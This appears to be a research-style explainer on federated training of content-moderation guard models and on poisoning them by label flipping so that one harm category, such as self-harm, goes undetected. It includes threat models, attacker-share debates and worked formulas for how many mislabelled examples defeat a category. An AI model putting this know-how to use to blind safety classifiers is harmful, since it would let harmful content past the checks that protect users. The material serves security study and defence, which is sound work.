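# Poisoning a federated moderation model so that it misses chosen categories of harm

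## How several organisations train one moderation model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not share. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model. Google researchers proposed the method in 2016 for mobile phones, and one of its first uses was next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard. Since about 2022, researchers have also tried it on content moderation, where the training data consists of private conversations, reported posts and company logs that their owners cannot or will not hand over.

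The server receives model updates but not the examples behind them, so it cannot check the examples' labels. Someone who controls a few clients can label examples of one kind of harm as harmless. This can cause category erasure, in which the shared model becomes much worse at catching that kind of harm but catches other kinds about as well as before, so its average scores barely change.

### From a written policy to a label

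A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt, a chatbot's reply or a social-media post, in the simplest case as harmful or harmless. Many guards also name a harm category, meaning one class in a moderation policy, such as self-harm or fraud. For example, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta fine-tuned to check prompts, replies or both against specific harm categories. Developers can switch categories on and off, which lets them trade missed violations against false refusals one category at a time.

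The categories come from a written taxonomy. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on the first model of the family, a builder needs a list of risks, which become the classifier's classes, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable text within each risk. An annotator (a person, or increasingly another model) reads an example, applies the guidelines and records the class. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reprints the Llama Guard 3 Vision taxonomy, which follows a list from the industry consortium MLCommons. The taxonomy's 13 categories include privacy, defamation, hate and indiscriminate weapons.

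These choices determine what the guard can detect. *GSPR* (2025) observes that common guards may fail on a policy from an unfamiliar taxonomy, such as rules on academic integrity. The guard learns the policy from labels, so whoever writes the labels for a category strongly influences what the guard learns to flag there.

Many studies discard the category of harm before training. *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2022) merged abuse, hate, racism and the other labels in its Twitter datasets into a single "harmful" class. *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2024) mapped the labels of four datasets to offensive or not offensive. A two-class model can still get worse at detecting one kind of harm, but this is hard to notice without measuring category recall,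 the share of harmful items in one category that the model flags. Nobody can compute category recall from a test set that does not record categories.

Even with two classes, average scores can hide poor performance on one of them. In one experiment by Leonidou and colleagues, 10 percent of each client's tweets were harmful. The model's overall precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were all 95 percent, yet it caught only half of the harmful tweets. Normal tweets made up 92 percent of the test set, so the model's success on them accounted for most of each score.

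### One round of federated training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the procedure that nearly all later work starts from. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes. For every small batch of examples it computes how the error changes with each parameter, and nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error.
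3. Each client returns its new parameters, or equivalently the difference from the model it received.
4. The server averages what comes back, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

The formula in the fourth step is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, Federated Averaging or FedAvg. For the clients that take part in a round it reads

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

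Here $t$ is the round number, and $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in that round. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and reaches the parameters $w^{k}_{t+1}$ after its local training. The clients in $S_t$ have $n$ training examples in total, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model.

It helps to rewrite the rule in terms of updates. Let $w_t$ be the model that the server sent out and $\Delta_k = w^{k}_{t+1} - w_t$ the update of client $k$. The weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the rule becomes

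$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Each client changes the shared model by its update multiplied by its share of the examples. A client with a tenth of the examples therefore moves the model by a tenth of its update. The server can't count the examples because it doesn't hold the data, so each client normally reports its own number of examples, $n_k$.

In FedAvg, every client starts each round from the same model, and this shared starting point can affect whether averaging the clients' parameters produces a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

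### Small updates for large models

Llama Guard 3 has billions of parameters, and sending all of them back and forth every round is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a way around this for fine-tuning in general. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of the original model fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $m$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while at $r = 8$ the two small matrices together have 65,536.

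For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to adapt two kinds of matrix at $r = 4$, which cut the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less. At 1 MB per second, the smaller file takes 35 seconds to upload and the larger one about four days. This saving has made LoRA popular in federated work on language models, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats that work as one of the main strands of LoRA research.

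There is a wrinkle in how the server averages. With two equally weighted clients, averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately and then multiplying gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

The average of the two clients' actual corrections would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. The cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, come from neither client's training, so what a client sends affects the shared model less directly than in plain FedAvg.

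### Uneven data

The textbook case of distributed training assigns examples to clients at random, so each client's data resembles the whole dataset. Statisticians call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues built their method for non-IID data, in which a client's examples can be very unrepresentative of the overall population. Clients also differ in how much data they hold. Organisations that train a moderation model together are likely to differ in both ways. For example, a bank's support desk collects fraud attempts, while a crisis line collects messages about self-harm.

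FedAvg as a whole tries to minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w)$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the average error of model $w$ on the examples of client $k$, and the sum runs over all clients. Suppose ten clients hold 1,000 examples each, and one of them holds all 200 examples about self-harm. Those examples make up a fifth of that client's data but only 2 percent of the joint total, and they carry 2 percent of the weight in $f$. Nine of the ten updates contain nothing about self-harm at all. The tenth comes from a specialist client, an honest participant that holds most of the examples of a rare category, and it will probably look unlike the other nine.

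### What the participants gain

The first reason to join is that one organisation rarely has enough labels of its own. Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, studied Mastodon, a microblogging network whose servers are run by independent administrators, often volunteers. They collected 219,577 posts from 50 servers and assumed that each administrator had time to label 128 posts per task. They fine-tuned a text classifier with 172 million parameters on each server's labels. These local models detected harmful posts with an average macro-F1 (the plain mean of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.63. Scores varied widely between servers, with one at 0.76 and another at 0.36.

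In FedMod, which has no central server, each server exchanges parameters with a few peers and averages them with FedAvg. Each server picks as peers those whose trending hashtags overlap most with its own, two by default. Average macro-F1 rose to 0.71 for harmful posts, from 0.69 to 0.73 for posts by bots, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for posts that need a content warning. Adding peers helped more when labels were scarce. Going from two peers to ten raised the score for harmful posts by 20 percent when each server had labelled 16 posts, and by 4 percent when each had labelled 128.

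Results disagree on how much accuracy a model loses when organisations don't pool their data. Several use AUROC (also AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Leonidou and colleagues split a collection of tweets among 50 artificial clients, each with 1,000 tweets, half of them harmful. Federated training reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for a classifier trained on all the data in one place. With 100 tweets per client, on five datasets, federated training scored 9 to 18 points lower than centralised training. They call this close to the centralised result, which is generous. All their clients also had the same mix of harmful and normal tweets, which made federated training easier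 than it would be on real data.

They also added differential privacy, a technique that limits what an outsider can work out from the finished model about whose data went into it. Each client shrinks its update to a maximum size, and the server adds random noise to the sum. The strength of the privacy guarantee is measured by ε, with lower values meaning more privacy. Without noise, the model reached an AUC of 0.85 after 100 rounds. With noise, AUC was 0.80 at ε = 5 and 0.75 at ε = 3, and at ε = 1.5 it was 20 percent below the version without noise.

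At the other extreme, Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, found no loss. Prompt injection is text that smuggles instructions into a language model's input. Three clients with skewed data trained a simple linear classifier, and both the federated and the pooled version scored 100 percent. This is weak evidence about federation. The test set had 102 prompts, 51 of them malicious, and zero misses in 51 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of nearly 6 percent. Because both versions scored perfectly, the test could not show a difference between them. The paper also describes one client's data inconsistently, once as balanced and once as 90 percent malicious.

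The most developed system is FGLGuard, from *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It guards groups of language-model agents that work on a task by sending each other messages. FGLGuard treats a run as a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as edges. A small neural network of about half a million parameters gives each agent a risk score. Before an agent calls a tool or gives a final answer, FGLGuard checks the scores of that agent and the agents that send it messages. If the highest score is above a threshold, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the call or answer.

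Each operator trains the network on its own runs, with a judge model, human annotators or a programmatic check supplying the labels. The local objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the shared model:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^{(r)} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the client's current parameters, $\theta^{(r)}$ the shared model of round $r$, and $\mu$ a small constant, here 0.01. The server then averages the results, giving each domain of data the same total weight. At the end the clients send scores and labels from their validation runs, without the text, and the server sets a threshold that keeps false alarms within a budget.

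Yu and colleagues compared four ways of getting such a guard on three benchmarks of agent behaviour, measured in AUROC:

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector, no retraining | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 |
| Each operator alone | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| Earlier detector, retrained on pooled data | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| FGLGuard, federated | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

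The gain over each client training alone is solid, but it is less certain that federated training beats training on pooled data. The pooled model is the earlier detector, G-Safeguard, which builds its inputs somewhat differently, so part of the federated model's lead may come from the inputs. On AgentDojo the lead is 0.004 on a test set of 47 runs. The four clients in this comparison also held random, even shares of the data.

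The results changed when the clients' shares of the data were skewed. In the most extreme split on Agent-SafetyBench, half the clients had no unsafe runs. Clients training alone scored 0.509, plain FedAvg 0.522 and FGLGuard 0.578, while pooled training stayed around 0.70. FGLGuard therefore closed about a third of the gap between training alone and pooling.

### Coverage rests on whoever holds the examples

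FGLGuard's second set of experiments trained a shared guard across eight clients, two from each of four domains. Three domains were the benchmarks above, and the fourth was a collection of attacks through the tools that agents call. In every domain, the shared guard came within 0.03 AUROC of pooled training. To test whether an operator could instead borrow a guard from another domain, Yu and colleagues trained one on each domain separately and tested it on the others. For each domain, the three outside guards had an average AUROC between 0.537 and 0.573, barely better than chance, so a domain gained coverage only when its own operators joined the training with their own data.

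Zampieri and colleagues found much the same in a simpler setting. They trained one text classifier per dataset, averaged the parameters once, and fine-tuned the result briefly on one of the datasets. The classifier trained only on the first dataset, AHSD, scored a macro-F1 of 0.926 on AHSD, 0.699 on OLID, 0.630 on HASOC and 0.586 on HateXplain. Averaging it with the OLID classifier raised the OLID score to 0.830, while the scores on HASOC and HateXplain, whose classifiers were not in the average, fell to 0.610 and 0.554. Adding the HASOC classifier raised the HASOC score to 0.766, but the score on HateXplain, still not included, reached only 0.636. With all four classifiers in the average, however, most of the gains disappeared and the AHSD score dropped to 0.716, perhaps because the parameters were averaged once rather than over many rounds.

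In *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) simulated four clients, each the only one with examples of hate speech against a particular group in a particular language: Black people and LGBTQ people in Afrikaans, and LGBTQ people and victims of the war in Ukraine in Russian. Each client trained on at most 15 sentences. With all 15 sentences and the larger of two text models, federation improved F1 by 0.15 for the client with Afrikaans examples about Black people and by 0.02 to 0.04 for the others. The paper describes the benefit as consistent, but with the smaller model and 15 sentences, three of the four clients did worse than when they trained alone. If the client with Afrikaans examples about Black people leaves or sends false labels, no other client has examples that could make up for it.

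The same is true, to a lesser degree, of FGLGuard's federation of eight clients, where each domain has a quarter of the weight in the average. If a domain's two clients are the same size, each controls an eighth of the model's training and half of the examples in that domain. An operator who wanted to damage the guard in that domain would care about its share of the domain's examples.

### Simulations, and one near-test of hostile clients

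None of these systems runs in production, and few of the experiments include anything like an attacker. The largest models they train are text encoders with a few hundred million parameters, which are smaller than Llama Guard 3.

| Study | Clients | Status | Hostile clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonidou and colleagues | 10 to 628 artificial Twitter users | Simulation | Not tested; the threat considered is inference of private data |
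| Zampieri and colleagues | Four public datasets | Simulation | No test reported |
| Ye and colleagues | Four, one per target group and language | Simulation | No test reported |
| Jayathilaka | Three | Simulation | Left to future work |
| Zia and colleagues | 50 Mastodon servers | Real posts, offline experiment | Reversed labels at 25 and 50 percent of servers |
| Yu and colleagues | Four or eight operators | Simulation | Not tested in the paper or its supplement |

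FedMod is the exception. Zia and colleagues tested what happens when servers with opposite moderation policies train together by swapping every harmful and harmless label on a quarter of the servers. The average macro-F1 of the remaining servers fell by 8 percent but was still almost 5 percent higher than with local training. With half the servers reversed, FedMod did worse than local training. Zia and colleagues describe the set-up as deliberately unrealistic for honest administrators, but add that malicious actors might do the same on purpose. They leave reputation schemes and other protections to later work.

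Reversing every label is a crude attack that shows up in the overall score. The labels in this experiment came from Perspective, a Google service that rates text on several attributes, including toxicity and threat. Zia and colleagues counted a post as harmful if any attribute passed the threshold, and kept only that verdict. If the servers that reversed their labels had done so only for threats, the reported scores could not have shown which kind of harm the model had stopped catching.

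## What the attacker controls and how the damage is measured

An attacker who wanted the model to miss one category of harm might control a single client and leave most of its labels correct, unlike the hostile servers in Zia and colleagues' test. Comparing such different attacks requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker controls, knows and wants to achieve.

### What the attacker holds and can change

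The usual threat model has an honest server and some hostile clients. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways to obtain such clients. Attackers can add their own devices, compromise honest participants' devices, or bribe participants. If the clients are organisations, the hostile ones could be a member that joined in bad faith, a member with a corrupt annotator, or a member that took money. Vetting new members would help only against the first.

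In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples or labels and then lets the client train normally. Label flipping, one form of data poisoning, gives examples of one class the label of another. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself before sending it. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that a model poisoner can send any update, while a data poisoner can only send one that some set of examples would produce. But data poisoning takes far less access. On a phone, a model poisoner has to break into the device and tamper with the training, whereas a data poisoner only has to change the stored data. An organisation that runs its own client can do either.

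Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows:

- **The shared model.** Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a data poisoner on a phone never sees the shared model. In a federation where every member trains in every round, a hostile member receives it each time.
- **Other clients.** Some published attacks use the updates of honest clients. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reject this as impractical, since the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline for its own update.
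- **The aggregation rule.** Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, separate attacks tailored to a known rule from attacks that work without knowing it. An attacker who guessed that the server has no special protection would often be right. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms, and for 11 of them they found no security guarantee against poisoning.

Label flipping requires none of this knowledge. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, attackers can change only their own training data and don't need to know the model's architecture or what the other clients' data looks like.

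### Four aims

An attacker might want any of four results from a poisoned guard model:

| Aim | What the finished model does | Where the damage shows |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Makes more mistakes of every kind | Overall accuracy |
| Category erasure | Misses harmful items in a chosen category | Recall in that category |
| Backdoor | Misses harmful items that contain a trigger, such as a particular phrase | Tests on items with the trigger |
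| Over-blocking | Flags harmless items on a chosen topic | False alarms on that topic |

Much of the research on robust aggregation concerns general degradation, also called untargeted or Byzantine poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues study only this aim, as do Mouri and colleagues. Tolpegin and colleagues study the counterpart of category erasure in image recognition. Their attacker wants high error on particular classes and little change elsewhere, which makes detection less likely.

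Only people who know the trigger can use a backdoor, while category erasure lets through anyone's harmful posts in the erased category. A backdoor is also harder to find with an ordinary test set, because the test items don't contain the trigger.

A client could cause over-blocking by flipping labels in the other direction, for example by labeling harmless posts about a political group as hate. In the taxonomy of Shejwalkar and colleagues, this is an attack on availability, because it denies legitimate users a service. Category erasure is an attack on integrity, because harmful material evades detection while the service otherwise works normally.

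### Recall in the target category and elsewhere

For a harm category $c$, category recall is

$$R_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c}$$

where $TP_c$ is the number of harmful items in the category that the model flags and $FN_c$ the number it misses. Tolpegin and colleagues use the same formula under the name class recall, but they count an item as a success only if the model picks the right class. A guard model that flags a fraud attempt as hate has still flagged it.

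The success of category erasure is measured by how far $R_c$ falls compared with the same training without an attack, and its stealth by how little recall changes in the other categories. For backdoors, researchers report an attack success rate. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, define it as the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, excluding inputs whose true label is already that one.

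Overall recall can hide a large loss in a small category because it is a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_c p_c R_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of harmful test items that belong to category $c$. Suppose a test set has 10,000 harmful items, 200 of them (2 percent) about self-harm, and the model catches 90 percent of the items in each category. An attack lowers recall for self-harm from 0.90 to 0.60 and changes nothing else. The model now catches 120 self-harm items instead of 180, and 8,940 harmful items in total instead of 9,000. Overall recall therefore falls from 0.900 to 0.894, a drop of 0.6 percentage points. If the model missed every self-harm item, overall recall would still fall by only 1.8 points.

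A plain mean over categories is more sensitive. With the 13 categories of the Llama Guard 3 Vision taxonomy, the same attack would lower the mean by 2.3 points. An operator might notice the drop but wouldn't know which category to look at.

Tolpegin and colleagues measured a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When 40 percent of the clients labelled their dog images as cats, the shared model's recall for dogs fell to zero, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent. The unpoisoned model recognised about 69 percent of the dogs, and dogs were a tenth of the test images, so missing all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The model must therefore have improved on other classes, perhaps because it no longer mistook cats for dogs.

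A single measurement at the end of training can also mislead, because an attack's effect can vary a lot from round to round. Chen and colleagues average backdoor success over the last tenth of the rounds and report its spread. On a dataset of purchase records, a backdoor reached a high success rate, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at the same setting, which an operator would probably have noticed.

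### Why experiments need a run without an attack

Uneven data can lower recall in rare categories even when every client is honest, so low recall alone is not a sign of poisoning. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *SafeLM*, report F1 for seven classes of network traffic in a federation of 50 clients without an attack. They varied how unevenly each class was split among the clients by drawing the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, where a smaller α means more uneven data.

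| Class | Even split | α = 1.0 | α = 0.1 | Fall, even split to α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.018 |
| DoS | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| DDoS | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.019 |
| Port scan | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.032 |
| Brute force | 0.963 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.040 |
| Web attack | 0.939 | 0.924 | 0.881 | 0.058 |
| Bot | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.854 | 0.073 |
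| Mean of classes | 0.966 | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.037 |

F1 for the rare class "Bot" (infected machines under remote control) fell four times as far as F1 for "Benign". Someone who compared a poisoned model trained on unevenly split data with a clean model trained on evenly split data would attribute both drops entirely to the attacker.

The table is only indirect evidence about moderation. Mohammad and Bayazıt call the task harmful-content detection, but the data are records of network connections. The scores for the even split probably don't come from the language model that SafeLM fine-tunes, because they match the paper's scores for a federated random forest (a collection of decision trees). The paper reports 1,000 test items per class, but its hits and misses for Bot add up to 906. Rarity may not be the only cause, since Mohammad and Bayazıt also blame the resemblance between some attacks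 and benign traffic. The kind of unevenness matters too. When each client had two or three dominant classes, F1 for Bot fell only to 0.918.

A fair baseline keeps the same clients and the same uneven split of data, but has the hostile clients train honestly. A second baseline, which leaves those clients out, is useful when the attacker holds many of the category's examples. It shows how much recall the federation would lose if those clients withdrew, and any further loss comes from the false labels.

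Lian and colleagues found that a line of earlier research had used the wrong baseline. Those studies had compared several attackers, each training on one piece of a trigger, with a single attacker who used the whole trigger, and had credited the difference to splitting the trigger. In 875 training runs on images, Lian and colleagues varied the number of attackers and the splitting of the trigger separately. Adding attackers raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning.

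In practice, an operator has no such baseline. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85 percent.

### The dispute over how many clients an attacker can hold

Defence papers often assume that a large minority of clients is hostile. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) allows any hostile share below half and lets the attackers coordinate, a setting it describes as standard. *DP2Guard* (2025) allows up to half, and *FIDELIS* (2025) reports tests with 5 to 45 percent hostile clients among 50, 100 or 150. Tolpegin and colleagues tested hostile shares of 2 to 50 percent.

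Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that such shares are unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of the clients would control 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per device, buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. When 0.1 percent of clients poisoned their data and the server simply averaged the clients' updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6 to 85.1 percent.

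Chen and colleagues also consider the usual 20 to 50 percent of clients unrealistic. They use 1 to 10 percent instead, which is still at least ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. In their simulations, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round. Several backdoors that had looked reliable under idealised conditions became weak or erratic, especially on tabular data. Several attacks still had high success rates on two text datasets, film reviews and news articles, so controlling only a small share of clients doesn't rule out targeted attacks on text classifiers.

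Both groups rely heavily on random selection, which often leaves the attacker out of a round. If 0.1 percent of a very large population is hostile and the server picks 50 clients for each round, about 95 percent of rounds contain no hostile client.

### A federation of ten or twenty organisations

The argument from random selection fails for a small federation, because all members normally train in every round and a single hostile member is already 5 or 10 percent of the clients.

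| Federation | Hostile share | Rounds with no hostile client |
|---|---|---|
| Very large population, 50 picked per round | 0.1% | 95% |
| 100 clients, 10 picked per round | 10% | 33% |
| 20 organisations, all taking part | 5% (one member) | None |
| 10 organisations, all taking part | 10% (one member) | None |

Taking part every time probably matters as much as the number of clients the attacker controls. In one of Lian and colleagues' experiments, a single attacker who submitted four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers. That experiment used visual triggers in images, so it is only weak evidence about category erasure in text.

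Shejwalkar and colleagues argue separately that, in federations of organisations, it is very hard to break into a bank or hospital and stay there long enough to alter its updates, and that members are bound by contract. They therefore tested only data poisoning by the organisations' own users, in a federation of 50 organisations. The poisoning had no effect on the model, even with plain averaging.

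This result is weak evidence about category erasure. One organisation makes up 2 percent of the clients in a federation of 50, but 10 percent in a federation of ten. The attacks also aimed to degrade the model generally, and Shejwalkar and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which hardly changes when a model stops detecting a small category. They note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, while untargeted label flipping has no effect even without defences.

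The argument from contracts is stronger, but it would apply much less to volunteers who run Mastodon servers than to banks with a formal agreement and a reputation to lose. With FedMod's default of two peers, one hostile peer would supply a third of the average if all three servers had equally many labels. A contract also does little to stop a single dishonest annotator.

Mouri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Shejwalkar and colleagues, but for different reasons. They write that attackers typically need about 20 percent of the clients, and that coordinated attacks on several trusted organisations are unrealistic because they would be hard to mount and easy to detect. Lian and colleagues disagree and consider colluding organisations a realistic adversary. In a federation of ten, experiments with 40 or 50 percent hostile clients assume that four or five members conspire, which does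 seem far-fetched. Experiments with 5 or 10 percent assume only one bad member and no coordination.

At those shares, the measured damage is modest when the data is evenly spread. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments with 50 clients, recall for dogs fell by 3.2 points when 4 percent of clients were hostile and by 7.9 points when 10 percent were. Each client held a random sample of the data, so 10 percent of the clients had about 10 percent of the dog images. A specialist client could be one of twenty members while holding much of the data for its category, so its share of the clients would greatly understate its influence on that category.

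## How mislabelled examples remove one category

To make a guard model miss self-harm, a hostile client labels its texts about self-harm as safe, leaves the rest of its data unchanged and trains as usual. With this method, called label flipping, a client's influence on a category is easy to calculate.

### From one false label to the shared model

Take a guard with a single output, the probability $p$ that a text is harmful. The label $y$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, an error that grows as the model gives the labelled answer a lower probability:

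$$\ell = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The model gets $p$ from a raw score $z$, the logit, through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a higher score means a higher probability. The error changes with the score by

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y$$

and training moves the score in the opposite direction. Suppose the model gives a self-harm text a probability of 0.9. If the label is "harmful", the derivative is −0.1 and training raises the score a little. If the label is "safe", the derivative is 0.9 and training lowers the score nine times as hard. False labels therefore pull hardest when the model is confident and right.

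In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues derive the same expression for models with one output per class. When a hostile client labels cats as dogs, its training lowers the "cat" output and raises the "dog" output for pictures of cats, while honest clients' training does the reverse. The researchers had one client train twice on CIFAR-10, first honestly and then with its cats labelled as dogs. The two complete updates, with about 11 million parameters, were almost equally large and only 0.41 degrees apart in direction. In the parameters that feed the "cat" and "dog" outputs, the poisoned update was nearly three times as large as the honest one, and the angle between them was 115 degrees. The false labels hardly change the update to most of the model, which helps explain why it still recognises other classes.

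The server then averages the updates. Suppose each client takes one training step per round on all its data, with step size $\eta$. The update of client $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = -\frac{\eta}{n_k} \sum_{i \in D_k} (p_i - y_i)\, \nabla z_i$$

where $D_k$ is the client's set of $n_k$ examples and $\nabla z_i$ describes how the score of example $i$ responds to each parameter. FedAvg multiplies this update by $n_k/n$, so $n_k$ cancels and the shared model changes by

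$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k = -\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, \nabla z_i$$

where the last sum runs over the examples of all clients. This is the step the model would take if someone had pooled all the data, false labels included. Every example has the same weight, $1/n$, whoever holds it.

### Where true and false labels balance

Suppose the honest clients hold $H$ examples of a category, labelled harmful, and the hostile clients hold $M$ similar ones, labelled safe. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it gives them all the same $p$. Their combined pull on the score is then proportional to

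$$H(p - 1) + Mp$$

The pull is zero, and the score stops moving, when

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+M}$$

The fitted probability of "harmful" in a given category is the honest weight divided by the sum of the honest and poisoned weights. The formula doesn't include the number of hostile clients or the amount of data in other categories. Shah and Ghosh (2026) arrive at a ratio of the same form for image generators in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*.

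The result holds if the server weights clients by their number of examples, each client takes one step per round, and the model is flexible enough to fit this category separately from the others. It also depends on clients reporting their numbers of examples accurately. A client that overstated its number or scaled up its update would influence the model more than its data warrants.

A guard that flags texts above a probability of 0.5 misses the category once $M$ is larger than $H$. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would mean the attacker needs more than three times as many examples as the honest clients, but it would also produce more false alarms.

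### Fifty clients and one rare category

Suppose 45 honest clients and five hostile ones hold 1,000 examples each. Four of the honest clients have 100 self-harm texts each, and the other 41 have none. Each hostile client has 200 self-harm texts and labels them safe. Then $H$ is 400, $M$ is 1,000 and the fitted probability is 400/1,400, or 0.29. The guard misses the category, although only 2 percent of the data is poisoned.

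If a well-trained guard initially gave these texts a probability of 0.9, the 400 correctly labelled examples would push the score up with a combined strength of 400 × 0.1 = 40, and the 1,000 mislabelled ones would push it down with 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. As the probability fell, the upward push would grow and the downward push would weaken, until both reached about 286 at a probability of 0.29.

The same attack fails if every honest client holds 100 self-harm texts, because the fitted probability is then 4,500/5,500, or 0.82. The table also shows the possible effect of a single hostile client.

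| Honest examples of the category | Poisoned examples | Fitted probability | At a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 (45 clients) | 1,000 (five clients) | 0.82 | Flagged |
| 1,000 (ten clients) | 1,000 (five clients) | 0.50 | On the line |
| 400 (four clients) | 1,000 (five clients) | 0.29 | Missed |
| 400 (four clients) | 200 (one client) | 0.67 | Flagged |
| 100 (one client) | 200 (one client) | 0.33 | Missed |
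| None | 200 (one client) | 0 | Missed |

This helps settle a disagreement in the literature. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites an argument that averaging can dilute mislabelled examples until the attack largely fails. This happens in the first row, because 45 honest clients hold correct examples of the same category. In the third row, the other 41 honest clients have no correct examples of the category, so they cannot dilute the false labels.

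Even a diluted attack can reduce recall, because some harmful texts resemble harmless ones. If the model also can't distinguish the category's texts from $S$ correctly labelled harmless texts, the fitted probability becomes $H/(H+M+S)$. With 4,500 honest examples and 4,000 harmless look-alikes, a clean model would assign the texts a probability of 0.53 and flag them. Adding 1,000 false labels lowers the probability to 0.47, and the guard misses them.

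### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes where training ends if it runs long enough. A real guard usually starts from a language model that learned a good deal about self-harm in pretraining. If the federation stops after a few rounds, or trains only a small part of the model, the guard may never reach the balance point. Pretraining can therefore protect a category for a while, but it doesn't add any correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

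Training on related categories can also help protect the one under attack. A model that learns about threats from honest clients may still flag some violent hate speech even if all its direct examples of hate are mislabelled. False labels in one category can also weaken detection in related ones. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes a version of label flipping based on the idea that an attack succeeds more easily between classes whose examples look similar to the model. In a guard the false label is "safe", so the most exposed categories are probably those whose texts resemble harmless ones, as messages about self-harm can resemble messages about grief.

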